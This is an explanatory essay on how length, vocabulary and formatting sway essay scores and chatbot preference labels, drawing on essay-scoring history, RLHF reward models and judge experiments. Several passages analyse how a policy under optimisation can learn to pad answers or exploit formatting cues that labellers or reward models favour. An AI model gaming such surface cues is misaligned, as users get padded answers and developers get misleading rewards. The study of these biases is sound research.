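# What essay scoring teaches about length, vocabulary and formatting in preference judgments

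## What essay scoring and preference labelling have in common

Essay scoring turns a piece of writing into a number. Zhang (2013) reports in *Contrasting Automated and Human Scoring of Essays* that candidates for the GRE, the American admission test for graduate school, wrote more than 1.3 million essays in 2012. Human raters are slow and expensive at that volume, so testing companies also use automated essay scoring, software that predicts the mark a human rater would give.

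In preference labelling, a company that trains a chatbot collects pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a person or an AI model (the labeller) marks the better answer in each pair. The company then trains the chatbot to write answers like the ones labellers choose.

In both essay scoring and preference labelling, judges tend to reward features that usually accompany good writing, such as length, uncommon words and a tidy layout, but a writer can supply these without writing well. Test designers have worked on this problem since the 1960s, and most of the useful terms for it come from them.

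### What a mark should measure

Testers call the quality a score is meant to measure a construct. In *Construct Validity, Length, Score, and Time in Holistically Graded Writing Assessments* (2012), Les Perelman, a writing teacher at MIT and a persistent critic of machine marking, uses the word for things that no instrument measures directly, such as intelligence, creativity, critical thinking and writing ability. The helpfulness of a chatbot's answer is a construct in the same sense.

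In *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, Messick (1995) describes two ways a score can miss its construct: underrepresentation and construct-irrelevant variance. An essay mark underrepresents writing ability if it ignores the quality of the argument, and it contains irrelevant variance if it rises with neat handwriting. Handwriting is then a construct-irrelevant feature, meaning a property of the text that affects the score but isn't part of what the score should measure. The case that matters most here is what Messick calls "construct-irrelevant easiness", in which some people score too high because they respond to clues unrelated to the ability being tested.

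Deciding what is irrelevant takes an argument, and Messick calls it "a tricky and contentious issue". Skill in explaining mathematics looks irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge, but it is part of the broader construct that American mathematics teachers call mathematical power. Length and formatting raise the same problem, since a longer essay may contain more evidence and numbered steps may help someone repair a tap. The question is often easier when a writer could change a surface cue (length, vocabulary, layout or tone) without changing the content, because the content can't then explain a change in the score.

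Essay raters work from a rubric, which describes what an essay must show to earn each mark. In the current TOEFL, the English test run by Educational Testing Service (ETS), the top level of the rubric for the email task requires elaboration that "effectively supports the communicative purpose". TOEFL and GRE raters both give a holistic score, which is one mark for the whole response. ETS says GRE raters judge an essay's overall quality on a six-point scale. The rival IELTS test uses analytic scores, with separate marks for the response to the task, coherence, vocabulary and grammar, according to *Comparing New TOEFL 2026 with Former TOEFL 2023 and IELTS* (Ren and Blackhurst, 2026), which IELTS itself published. A plain preference label is more holistic than any essay mark, since it reduces everything about two answers to a single choice.

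Holistic judgment leaves room for the halo effect, which Zhang lists among common rater errors and in which an impression of one characteristic spreads to the whole essay. Testing companies try to limit such errors with training, certification and calibration tests, and they check the result by comparing one rater's marks with another's. The usual statistic is quadratic weighted kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and penalises each disagreement by the square of its size. *Empirical Comparison of Encoder-Based Language Models and Feature-Based Supervised Machine Learning Approaches* (2026) uses the example of an essay that should get a 6 but is given a 0 or a 5. Quadratic weighted kappa penalises the 0 thirty-six times as heavily as the 5.

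Rangel and Davalos (2026), in *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, take a kappa of 0.70 (1 is perfect agreement) as the threshold for operational machine scoring, and essay length alone almost reached it in their data. Two raters who are both impressed by long words will also agree very well, so agreement is weak evidence about the construct the scores are meant to measure.

### Fitting a program to human marks

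Ellis Page of the University of Connecticut started the first essay-scoring project in 1964, and in 1966 he coined the terms "trin" and "prox". A trin is an intrinsic quality that interests a human judge, such as apt word choice. A prox is something a computer can measure to approximate a trin, such as the proportion of words not on a list of common ones. Most later writers call these the construct and the proxy.

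*Statistical and Linguistic Strategies in the Computer Grading of Essays* (Page, 1967) described the procedure, and its outline is still used. At least four teachers judged each of 272 essays by pupils in grades 8 to 12. The researchers guessed which measurable properties might correlate with those judgments and chose thirty, including the number of commas and apostrophes, the essay's length and whether it had a title. Clerks typed the essays onto punched cards, a program measured the thirty properties, and multiple regression found the weights that best reproduced the teachers' marks.

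The individual proxes that correlated most strongly with the teachers' judgments were the spread of word length within an essay (.53) and average word length (.51). Together, all thirty proxes reached a correlation of .71. Page also took weights from 138 essays and used them to grade 138 others. The correlations among four human judges and the computer ranged from .44 to .61, and Page printed them under the heading "Which One is the Computer?" The program largely ignored word order, as he acknowledged, so the same sentences written backwards would have received much the same grade.

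The regression gives a prox its weight because it went with good marks in one sample of essays, whose authors were not writing for a computer. Nothing in the method ties the prox to the trin once writers know about it. Perelman (2020), in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, compares this to judging a householder by the bookshelves: a wall of books suggests a well-read owner, but interior decorators buy books by the foot. (Perelman and three students had by then obtained top marks for computer-generated gibberish.)

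The best-documented descendant of Page's program is e-rater, which ETS has used since 1999. Attali and Burstein (2006), in *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2*, cut its features from more than sixty to ten, chosen so that each would correspond to something a teacher would recognise:

| What it stands for | What e-rater version 2 measures |
|---|---|
| Grammar, usage, mechanics, style (four features) | Errors of each kind per word of text |
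| Organisation | Discourse elements present (introduction, thesis, main points, support, conclusion), against a five-paragraph model |
| Development | Average length of those elements |
| Vocabulary (two features) | Rarity of the words; average number of letters per word |
| Use of vocabulary that suits the question (two features) | The score level whose sample essays have the most similar words; similarity to the words of the top-scoring essays |

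Perelman's earlier chapter describes organisation as a count of the essay's parts, which is roughly right. Strictly, the program measures how far the essay falls short of a minimum five-paragraph essay, so a missing conclusion lowers the score and a fourth main point adds nothing. To produce a score, e-rater puts the ten features on a common scale, takes a weighted average, and rescales the result so that its mean and spread match those of a human rater's scores. Attali and Burstein allowed experts to set the weights by judgment. When they instead set the weights by regression on more than 25,000 essays, organisation and development generally had the largest weights, while the two features based on the essay's particular words made up 15 per cent of the total weight on average.

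Attali and Burstein tried to keep the features independent of length, but only partly succeeded. The number of elements multiplied by their average length is close to a word count, and Perelman reports that Attali and a colleague later found they could replace both with the word count. Length also affects the error rates, because the program adds one to every error count before dividing by the number of words. A short essay with no mistakes therefore gets a worse error rate than a long one with none.

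Automated essay scoring has changed more in technique than in principle. Manna et al. (2025) explain in the *TOEFL iBT® Technical Manual* that the scoring engine for the TOEFL writing tasks learns to predict human marks from features of the response. One of its features for content and elaboration is the number of sentences. On a sample of 1,914 writing responses, the engine's scores correlated .86 with the average human mark, while the correlation between two humans was .85. Ren and Blackhurst, who write for a competing test, object that a candidate can raise such an indicator with a longer and only loosely related reply. The high correlation does not rule this out, because it was measured on responses from ordinary candidates. It also does not show what the human raters were rewarding, and Zhang warns that an automated system can inherit the biases of the raters whose marks it learned from.

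Large language models can score essays without hand-built features. A tester gives the model the rubric and the essay and asks for a mark. Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2024) point out in *Validity Arguments for Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* that such a model has no explicit connection to human ratings unless someone fine-tunes it on them, and that the reasons for its marks are hard to trace. A model used this way, on essays or chatbot answers, is called an LLM judge.

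### From preference pairs to a trained chatbot

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the standard method for training on preferences. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, breaks it into three steps: train a language model to follow instructions, collect preference data and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the language model against the reward model.

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number, the reward. Labelers, however, supply no numbers, only choices. The usual bridge between the two is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If answers A and B have rewards rA and rB, then

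P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Equal rewards give a probability of one half. A gap of 1 in A's favour gives 73 per cent, and a gap of 2 gives 88 per cent. Training adjusts the reward model to make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible. In the notation of *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025), it minimises the average of −log P over the preferred answers. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on reward differences, which is closely related to what Page did with his punched cards. The main difference is that Page chose thirty proxes and could print them in a table, whereas a neural network finds its own proxes, which nobody has listed.

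The language model in training is called the policy. It writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. To stop the policy from drifting into text unlike the reward model's training data, developers subtract from each answer's reward a penalty for distance from the starting model. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) gives this penalty as β times the logarithm of the ratio between the answer's probability under the policy and its probability under the starting model. A small β lets the policy move far from the starting model. Direct preference optimisation, a common alternative summarised in *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (2025), skips the separate reward model and trains the policy directly on the preference pairs.

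Preference training is now one part of a longer process in which developers also train models on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and code. In Lambert's account, this leaves preference training to deal mainly with style and the subtle likes and dislikes that are hard to quantify. Surface cues and the construct are also hardest to tell apart in these areas.

### Where the parallel holds and where it stops

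| Essay testing | Preference training | What they share |
|---|---|---|
| Rater | Labeler | Supplies the judgment that everything else imitates |
| Scoring program | Reward model or LLM judge | Stands in for that judgment on new texts |
| Test-taker | Policy | Produces the texts and gains from a higher score |
| Coaching | Optimisation | Changes the texts so that they score higher |

Three differences limit how much anyone can carry across this table.

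Essay raters mark one text at a time on a scale, while preference labelers compare two. A mark of 2 shows that an essay is poor, but a choice between two poor answers looks the same in the data as a choice between two good ones. Rewards fitted to those choices have the same limitation, because adding 10 to the reward of every answer leaves the Bradley–Terry probabilities unchanged. So a finding that extra length adds half a point on a six-point scale does not convert into a share of comparisons won. Reading two answers side by side may also make a difference in length or layout more noticeable than it would be to a rater reading many essays in a row. Essay scoring can involve comparison too, since TOEFL raters learn their scale from benchmark responses, and LCES, a 2025 method cited in *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), has language models score essays through pairwise comparisons.

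Test-takers also have goals of their own. A student may pad an essay to get into graduate school, dislike doing it, and never do it again. A policy can seek a high score without any such motive, because the score itself shapes what it writes. Explanations of coaching that rest on anxiety or the price of tuition therefore don't apply to policies. The harm from padding differs too. A tester uses the essay as evidence about a person, so a padded essay leads to a wrong admission decision. A chatbot developer wants the answers themselves, and a policy that has learned to pad will pad the answers it gives users.

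The two differ most in how much pressure they put on the scorer. A candidate sits the test a few times and gets one mark each time, and the coach has to infer what the scorer rewards from published descriptions or old papers. A training run can have thousands of steps, with a reward for every answer the policy tries, and the policy can learn to use a rewarded feature that no human has noticed. According to Attali and Burstein, Page and a co-author conceded in 1995 that critics could expect a scoring program to work only on essays written in good faith. A version of this objection applies to a reward model even when nobody intends to cheat, because developers typically fit and check it on answers from the starting model, and optimisation then moves the policy away from those answers.

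Optimisation can also enlarge a bias that looked negligible in the labels. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) makes this point about reward errors in general. Suppose labellers choose the longer of two otherwise equal answers 55 per cent of the time. The Bradley–Terry formula turns this into a reward gap of 0.2. If β is 0.1, a policy trained to its optimum multiplies the odds of the longer answer by exp(0.2/0.1), or about 7.4. A starting model equally likely to write either answer would end up writing the longer one 88 per cent of the time.

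## How closely scores and preferences follow length in existing data

### Word counts and essay marks

In March 2005 the SAT, an admission test for American colleges, added a 25-minute essay. Perelman suspected that raters rewarded length, so he counted the words in every graded sample that the College Board, which runs the test, had made public. *SAT Essay Test Rewards Length and Ignores Errors* (Winerip, 2005) lists 54 samples, of which 15 came from a booklet for schools, 23 from the College Board's website and 16 from rater training. The shortest essays, at about 100 words, scored 1, and the longest, at about 400 words, scored 6. Perelman said that anyone who graded the samples by length, without reading them, would be "right over 90 percent of the time".

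Published samples are a poor guide to ordinary essays, though. A testing company presumably picks them to illustrate each mark clearly, and it needs examples of every mark. The samples therefore include a larger share of very bad and very good essays than a real set of scripts would, and a smaller share of borderline cases.

In *Does Quantity Equal Quality?*, the College Board researchers Kobrin, Deng and Shaw soon checked the claim on a larger sample, 2,820 essays from the first three sittings of the new test. Two raters marked each essay, and their marks added up to a score between 2 and 12. Word count had a correlation of .62 with this score and explained 39 per cent of its variance. An essay about 80 words longer than average tended to score one point higher. This is a strong relationship, but far too loose for grading essays by length alone. Predictions from length missed by about 1.4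 points on average, and one essay of only 220 words scored 11.

Kobrin and colleagues also looked at whether an essay reached the second page of the answer sheet, because some students believed that this alone would impress raters. Essays that reached it averaged 7.4, and the rest averaged 5.3. Word count explains most of that gap, but with word count held constant the averages were still 7.2 and 6.5, so large handwriting seems to be worth 0.7 points. I would not put much weight on this, because temporary staff counted the words by hand, and when a second person recounted some of the essays, the two totals were within two words of each other for only 77 per cent of them. Essays that reached the second page may simply have been longer than others with the same recorded word count.

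Other tests give similar figures. *Is a Long Essay Always a Good Essay?* (Fleckenstein, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) cites *Wordiness*, a review of research on response length that Powers wrote for ETS in 2005, and reports that most of the studies he reviewed found correlations between .50 and .70 between length and score. It also cites a TOEFL result from *Beyond Essay Length* (Chodorow and Burstein, 2004), where a formula containing only the number of words and its square explained 53 per cent of the variance in human ratings. The squared term lets the benefit of extra words shrink as an essay grows.

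Chodorow and Burstein found that the 1999 version of e-rater explained little of the human scores beyond what length predicted. The 2001 version did significantly better and depended less on length, because it gave more weight to the essay's topic and vocabulary. So the human scores reflected something besides length that a program could detect, though the 1999 version mostly didn't.

### What a time limit does to length

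Length and score are less closely related when writers have more time. Perelman collected results from College Board reports, a study by Milo Beckman and his own assessments at MIT. Length explained 40 to 60 per cent of the variance in scores when students had 25 minutes, about 20 per cent when they had an hour, and 10 per cent or less when they had 72 hours. He also cites a 1990 study by Norton of essays written for a first-year psychology course, with no time limit but a maximum of 1,250 words. Length explained 1.7 per cent of the variance in grades.

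Perelman attributes the link between length and scores to the task. A student who has 25 minutes to write about an unfamiliar question, with no target length, does best by writing as much as possible. Most academic and professional writing has an expected length range, and in his experience longer papers within that range are no better than shorter ones.

His comparison cannot isolate the effect of time, because the tests also differed in their students, raters and topics. A word limit also lowers the correlation, because length can't explain much of the variation in grades if every essay has between 1,100 and 1,250 words, whatever the raters prefer. The low correlations therefore don't show that raters of untimed essays are indifferent to length. This may not matter much to test designers, since a narrow length range keeps candidates from gaining marks by padding whether or not raters favor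 longer essays. A familiar topic and more time should also help, because they give candidates something to offer besides length.

Chatbot prompts, like the SAT essay, seldom say how long the answer should be. The best justification for rewarding length in the SAT essay is the time limit, because writing 400 words in 25 minutes is some evidence of fluency. That reasoning doesn't apply to a language model, which can write 400 words as easily as 100. A long answer from a chatbot may still contain more useful material, but its length is not evidence of skill.

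### Ability or bias

Longer essays could score higher because better writers write more, or because raters are too easily impressed by length. Fleckenstein and colleagues tried to separate these explanations in the first of two studies, which used English essays by eleventh-year students in Germany and Switzerland. The students had 30 minutes to write about whether a teacher's ability to relate to students matters more than knowledge of the subject. The 2,389 usable essays averaged 311 words, and trained ETS raters scored them on the TOEFL scale from 0 to 5.

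The researchers also measured each student's English proficiency by combining a school grade, a reading test, a listening test and the student's rating of his or her own writing. If long essays scored well only because proficient students wrote them, length should add little to a prediction that already includes proficiency. All of their predictions also controlled for country, gender, general cognitive ability and the time of year.

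| Information in the prediction, besides those four factors | Variance in scores explained |
|---|---|
| Proficiency | 38% |
| Length | 40% |
| Proficiency and length | 62% |

Adding length to proficiency explained another 24 percentage points of the variation in scores, and adding proficiency to length explained another 22, so the two were almost equally useful and mostly not interchangeable. More proficient students tended to write longer essays, but the correlation was only .36.

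Fleckenstein and colleagues thought these results could favour their "judgment bias assumption", that the effect of length comes at least partly from something irrelevant to writing ability. But their measure of proficiency is a weak point because it includes no writing test. A student may read and listen well but write slowly, or have trouble finding examples for an argument. Either problem would make the essay shorter and worse, and the lower score would look like an effect of length.

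The opposing view, called the appropriate heuristic assumption, is that length is a reasonable guide to quality in this kind of task. Kobrin and colleagues defended the SAT on these grounds, arguing that a writer needs a certain length to develop a point of view and that the scoring takes development into account. The argument is especially strong for writing in a foreign language, where limited vocabulary and grammar hold a writer back. It is weaker for emails, which people usually want to be short.

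Some findings do not settle whether raters are right to reward length. Two studies that Fleckenstein and colleagues cite found that scores followed length slightly more closely among experienced raters than among novices. The experienced raters may have learned that length is a valid sign of quality, or they may have become set in a bad habit. A study of primary school pupils found that length had a correlation of .62 with marks for content but only .09 with marks for grammar and spelling. This is evidence against a halo effect in which length improves every mark, but it does not show whether the longer texts had better content.

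More data of the same kind would not show whether raters reward length itself. Length and score would correlate positively if raters cared only about the quality of the argument and students with better arguments needed more words to set them out. They would also correlate positively if those raters also added half a point for every extra hundred words. To tell the two cases apart, a researcher needs a measure of essay quality that doesn't depend on a rater's opinion. Usually the only measure available is another rater's opinion, and that rater may share the bias. Fleckenstein and colleagues faced this problem in their second study, an experiment in which trainee teachers scored longer essays lower than experts did, and had to decide which group was mistaken. Kobrin and colleagues had already called for experiments with essays on the same topic that use the same examples and differ only in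 length.

Preference data has the same difficulty. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) define a feature as spurious if it adds no information about an answer's true quality once you know the prompt and the answer's other features. Applying this definition requires knowing the true quality, but labellers supply only choices. Many different reward functions fit the same choices equally well, however many choices there are. One may reward length itself, and another the detail that long answers tend to contain. Lamparth and colleagues also point out that length can be connected with quality in several ways at once. Length may then count as relevant under their definition, even if part of its effect comes from padding.

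### Turning essay scores into preference pairs

Essay researchers usually report correlations or explained variance, whereas people who study preference data count how often the longer answer wins. The same data can look very different depending on which kind of figure is used. Fleckenstein and colleagues published a table from which both can be calculated. It covers 1,308 of their essays that both raters gave the same score of 2, 3 or 4, divided by length into three nearly equal groups.

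| Score | Short (up to 261 words) | Medium (262–318) | Long (319 or more) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 147 | 33 | 15 | 195 |
| 3 | 260 | 299 | 204 | 763 |
| 4 | 22 | 110 | 218 | 350 |
| Total | 429 | 442 | 437 | 1,308 |

Now treat every two essays with different scores as a preference pair, in which the essay with the higher score is the chosen one. To count the pairs in which the chosen essay is also in a longer group, multiply each cell by the sum of the cells below and to the right of it:

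- 147 × (299 + 204 + 110 + 218) = 122,157
- 33 × (204 + 218) = 13,926
- 260 × (110 + 218) = 85,280
- 299 × 218 = 65,182

These add up to 286,545. Doing the same with the cells below and to the left gives 53,177 pairs in which the chosen essay is in a shorter group. So the chosen essay is the longer one in 84 per cent of the 339,722 pairs that differ in both score and length group.

Guessing the exact score from length works much less well. The best guess is 3 for a short or medium essay and 4 for a long one. These guesses are right for 777 of the 1,308 essays (260 + 299 + 218), or 59 per cent. Always guessing 3, whatever the length, would be right for 763 essays, or 58 per cent, so knowing the length group adds only 14 correct guesses.

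Both results are correct. More than half the essays have a score of 3, so 3 is a good guess for almost any essay, and knowing the length rarely changes that guess. Even among the long essays, 4 is only slightly more common than 3. The pairwise count leaves out pairs of essays with the same score, which removes most of the advantage of guessing 3. In the remaining pairs, the longer essay usually has the higher score, because short essays with a 4 and long essays with a 2 are both rare.

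The 84 per cent figure excludes 144,363 pairs in which the scores differ but both essays belong to the same length group. If a coin toss decides those pairs, the success rate falls to 74 per cent. The rate also depends on how far apart the scores are. Among pairs from different length groups, the longer essay has the higher score 82 per cent of the time when the scores are one point apart, and 95 per cent of the time when one essay has a 2 and the other a 4. This may partly explain why length did so well on Perelman's samples, which had scores from 1 to 6.

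For studies that report only a correlation r, there is a standard conversion. If length and score follow a joint normal distribution, the longer of two randomly chosen essays has the higher score with probability

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

The SAT correlation of .62 means that the longer of two essays gets the higher score about 71 per cent of the time. Powers's range of .50 to .70 gives 67 to 75 per cent, and Perelman's 72-hour essays, where length explains 10 per cent of the variance, give 60 per cent. These figures are approximate because real scores come in whole points, but they make it easier to compare essays with preference data, where 50 per cent means that length has no predictive value.

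In the essay table, 43 per cent of all possible pairs have equal scores. A labeller who has to choose between two answers can't leave out such ties, so they would have to pick a winner by something other than the score, and length is an obvious candidate.

### How often the longer answer wins

In preference datasets, the relationship between length and preference ranges from clear to almost absent. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) found a clear one in PRISM, a public dataset in which 1,396 people talked to chatbots and rated 29,347 answers from 1 to 100. Up to four models answered the same opening prompt, so the researchers could compare answers to one request from one person. Length, formatting and refusal language were at least as strongly associated with the ratings as the researchers' text-based measures of qualities such as factual accuracy and helpfulness.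 However, PRISM dates from late 2023 and its median answer had only 57 words, a length at which an extra sentence often adds something useful.

The participants had told the researchers beforehand how much they valued seven qualities, including factual accuracy, helpfulness and creativity. The survey had no question about length, and the relative importance they gave these qualities did not predict how much length affected their ratings. However, Chen and colleagues found that people whose comments on particular conversations asked for shorter answers gave length less weight, and people who asked for longer answers gave it more. A single length effect for the whole dataset therefore averages over people who want answers of different lengths.

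Anthropic's HH-RLHF, a widely used set of human choices between chatbot answers, shows a much weaker relationship. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports that chosen answers were on average only 2.87 words longer than rejected ones, and that length alone could not effectively distinguish the two. The difference is also small in the preference data for Tülu 3, an openly documented family of language models. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) gives average lengths of 443.9 tokens (words or pieces of words) for chosen answers and 441.3 for rejected ones. Each group used about 119,000 different words.

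Averages like these can come out equal even if length affected many choices, because labellers may prefer longer answers to some prompts and shorter answers to others. How developers produce the answers matters too. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* also describes preference data in which small, weak models wrote the rejected answers, and the chosen answers were generally shorter. The researchers suspect that the weak models sometimes repeated themselves until they reached the maximum length. A reward model trained on those pairs could learn to prefer short answers, even though the pairs don't reflect a human preference for brevity.

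In *JudgmentBench* (2026), length and quality are almost impossible to separate. The researchers generated answers of different intended quality, and the better answer was longer in 99.3 per cent of the pairs. Human judges preferred the better answer 66.9 per cent of the time, so they must also have preferred the longer one about two-thirds of the time. This result could reflect moderately good judgment or a moderate length bias. The researchers acknowledge the problem, and they reversed the lengths in a follow-up experiment.

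A correlation between length and preference is more informative when quality is measured separately. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) compared answers to clinical cases and found that winning answers were systematically longer than losing ones. The winning answers also tended to do worse on safety-critical criteria such as accuracy and harmlessness, which the researchers assessed separately. This is better evidence of bias than a correlation with length alone, because the extra length did not come with greater safety. It is still not conclusive, since a longer answer might be more complete or easier to understand without being safer. But a preference for longer, less safe answers is worrying in a medical chatbot, whatever the labellers' reasons.

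### Other features that predict the choice

Layout predicts choices too. Most of the evidence so far comes from researchers who picked a feature in advance and measured it. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) did this with 2,500 pairs from Skywork, a preference dataset that developers have used to train several reward models. Labellers chose the answer with a list-like structure 65.5 per cent of the time when the other answer lacked one, and the answer with jargon 54.4 per cent of the time when the other had none. The jargon figure is close to the 55 per cent in the earlier worked example of optimisation, but that example assumed otherwise equal answers, and the Skywork pairs also differ in content.

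Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, looked for features without choosing them in advance. They converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning and style, and took the difference between the two embeddings in each pair. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that represents each difference with a few active features out of 32. They gave a language model pairs in which a feature was especially strong and had it write a short description of the feature, such as "uses emojis". They discarded descriptions that did not match the feature on other pairs. Finally, they estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of winning, holding the difference in word count constant.

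They applied this method to seven datasets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding problems. The table lists some of the features related to length or layout.

| Dataset | Feature | Change in chance of winning (percentage points) | Share of pairs in which the feature differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena (visitors to a public website vote on answers) | Headings, lists or bold type | +19 | 45% |
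| Community Alignment (people choose among four answers from one model) | Prose instead of lists | −48 | 16% |
| Tülu 3 | Structured instructions, such as lists or steps | +27 | 23% |
| Tülu 3 | Short, minimal answer | −34 | 42% |
| Reddit (users vote on comments) | Long explanation or personal anecdote | +29 | 20% |
| HH-RLHF | Verbose, detailed answer | +2 | 25% |

Average lengths are a poor guide to how length affects preferences in Tülu 3. Chosen and rejected answers are almost equally long on average, yet a minimal answer is much less likely to win, at least on the subjective questions that Movva and colleagues kept. In HH-RLHF, however, the small effect fits the small difference in average length.

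Movva and colleagues found that a preference for structured formatting over prose appeared consistently across datasets, while preferences about tone varied. An informal style made an answer more likely to win on LMArena but less likely to win in PRISM. Flippant jokes helped on Reddit and LMArena and hurt in HH-RLHF. A developer who mixes these datasets, as is common, trains the reward model on conflicting preferences about tone and fairly consistent ones about formatting.

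Even the preference for lists isn't universal. In Community Alignment it varied more from person to person than any other preference, and Movva and colleagues estimate that 18 per cent of the labellers preferred paragraphs. Some of those who preferred lists had a sensible reason. One labeller, comparing routes for a cycling tour, explained that the list made the route easier to read and understand. Layout was part of what made that answer helpful, so whether the preference is a useful heuristic or a bias has a different answer there than it would for an essay broken into bullet points.

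Movva and colleagues say that their features correlate with labellers' choices but may not have caused them. They add that a model can learn a feature from preference data even if the feature had no effect on those choices. So even if labellers choose longer answers entirely because those answers are more informative, a reward model can learn to reward length itself.

An example from Community Alignment shows how this could happen with a feature that few people would think to check. Answers that emphasised environmental sustainability were 34 percentage points less likely to win. The examples suggest that labellers rejected these answers for raising sustainability when the user hadn't asked about it. Hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation, because three-quarters of the labellers described their politics as centrist or left-leaning. In one example, a user asked for stylish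 outfits for a formal event, and the rejected answer said that sustainability should come first and recommended renting or buying second-hand. The labeller was right to reject it, but a reward model trained on many such pairs might also give lower scores to answers that discuss sustainability when a user does ask about it.

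## Experiments on human judges that change only the surface

Experiments can separate the effect of a surface cue from that of quality, which analyses of existing scores can't. A researcher prepares two versions of a text that differ in one cue, gives them to comparable judges, and attributes any difference in marks to that cue. Each judge usually sees only one version, since someone who saw both would probably guess the purpose.

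How well these experiments hold quality fixed depends on the cue they change. Typing out a handwritten essay, mistakes included, keeps the words the same, so neither version can be better written. Swapping short words for long ones may change the quality, because some of the long words may not quite fit. Length is the hardest cue to isolate, because it is difficult to add 150 words to an essay without adding either content or obvious padding. Fleckenstein and colleagues therefore compared different essays that had received the same mark, so "equal quality" in their experiment means that two ETS raters had thought the essays equally good.

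### Length

The judges were 84 trainee English teachers at a German university, who had never rated essays of this kind. The researchers drew 45 essays from the 1,308 described earlier, five for each combination of three expert scores and three lengths. Each trainee rated nine essays, one from each combination, with the same rubric the ETS raters had used. The table gives their average ratings.

| Expert score | Short | Medium | Long |
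|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.33 | 1.61 | 1.49 |
| 3 | 3.04 | 3.15 | 2.85 |
| 4 | 3.95 | 3.58 | 3.76 |
| All essays | 3.11 | 2.78 | 2.70 |

The trainees broadly agreed with the experts about which essays were good, but they rated short essays higher than long ones, contrary to what the researchers expected. The gap came mostly from the weak essays, where it was 0.84 points, compared with 0.19 at the other two levels.

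Experimenters often report such gaps as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the marks spread. Fleckenstein and colleagues give a d of 0.94 for length, which would be a large effect. But they converted it from the test statistic of an analysis of repeated ratings by the same people, so it isn't comparable with most values of d. Dividing the overall gap of 0.41 points by the standard deviation of the ratings gives about 0.3.

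The result could mean that the trainees were biased against long essays or that the experts were biased towards them. Suppose an expert's mark is the essay's true quality plus b points if the essay is long, and a trainee's mark is the true quality plus t points if it is long. If a long and a short essay have the same expert mark, the long one must be b points worse, so the trainees will rate it t − b points higher than the short one. In the experiment, t − b was about −0.41. This would happen if the trainees ignored length and the experts added 0.41 points for it, if the experts ignored length and the trainees deducted 0.41, or if the experts added 0.61 and the trainees added 0.20. The experiment measures only the difference between the two groups' biases.

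Chance errors in the expert marks are an unlikely explanation. Long essays with a score of 2 were rare, and some probably got that score because both raters were too harsh by chance. New judges should therefore have scored these essays higher on average, but the trainees rated them lowest of all.

Fleckenstein and colleagues think it implausible that beginners are less biased than highly trained raters, so they treat at least part of the experts' preference for length as sound. They suggest that foreign-language teachers see writing mainly as a matter of avoiding mistakes, which are more numerous in long texts. The trainees may also have underestimated how hard it is to write a long essay in 30 minutes, because German school exams usually allow about 90. These explanations are reasonable, but the experts' training is weak evidence that their preference was right, because ETS had trained them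 to score five-paragraph essays, and the researchers say this training included "a keen appreciation of text length".

### Heavy style and long words

English teachers don't always reward the plain writing they recommend to students. In *Re-Evaluating Evaluating*, Williams describes research in which he and Rosemary Hake prepared pairs of essays that differed in style. The "verbal" version put the action into verbs, as in "This office needs to determine how it is going to resolve these matters." The "nominal" version turned the verbs into nouns, so the same sentence began "There is a need on the part of this office for a determination". Most of the teachers gave the nominal essays higher grades.

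Hake and Williams (1981) gave the two versions the same organisation, logic, content, handwriting and number of sentences, and put the deliberate errors in the same places, according to passages from their article quoted in the teacher's blog post *Week 2 review* (2015). According to Bostian (1982), in *Dysfunctional Pseudo-Elegance*, the teachers found more errors in the nominal versions and still graded them higher.

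High-school teachers favoured the nominal style whether the content was good or bad. College teachers favoured it when the content was good but preferred the plain version when the content was poor, apparently because they saw the nominal style as an attempt to hide how little the writer had to say.

Williams also reports that average grades fell as scrutiny of the teachers increased, most of all among high-school and junior-college teachers. Some teachers marked at home, others marked at the University of Chicago for a study they knew about, and a third group marked in a state examination where supervisors checked their work. Preference labels are less vulnerable to this problem because a labeller who becomes stricter with both answers can still choose the same one.

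Hake and Williams could not fully separate style from length, because turning verbs into nouns takes extra words. When Bostian rewrote two short science articles in three styles, the active version had 561 words and the nominal version 669, with no new information. Part of the teachers' preference for the nominal essays may therefore have been a preference for longer ones. Bostian also gave his articles to 266 students at the University of Wisconsin–Madison to read. They rated the active version more interesting, at 6.02 on a ten-point scale against 4.95 for the nominal one, and read more of it in the same time. They remembered about as much from either. Teachers may thus give better grades to a style that readers find less interesting.

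Fleckenstein and colleagues cite an experiment in which trainee teachers marked English essays whose vocabulary the researchers had made richer or poorer. Richer vocabulary raised both the overall mark and the mark for grammar.

Oppenheimer (2006), in *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity*, found the opposite. He first surveyed 110 Stanford undergraduates, and 86.4 per cent admitted to having used complicated language to make an essay seem more valid or intelligent. In his first experiment, he tested whether this works by asking 71 students to each read part of an application essay for graduate study in English and decide whether to admit the applicant. The students saw the original text, a highly complex version in which every noun, verb and adjective was replaced with its longest synonym in Microsoft Word's thesaurus, or a moderately complex version with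 a third as many replacements. On a scale from −7 (certain rejection) to +7 (certain admission), the original averaged 0.67, the moderately complex version −0.17 and the highly complex version −2.1.

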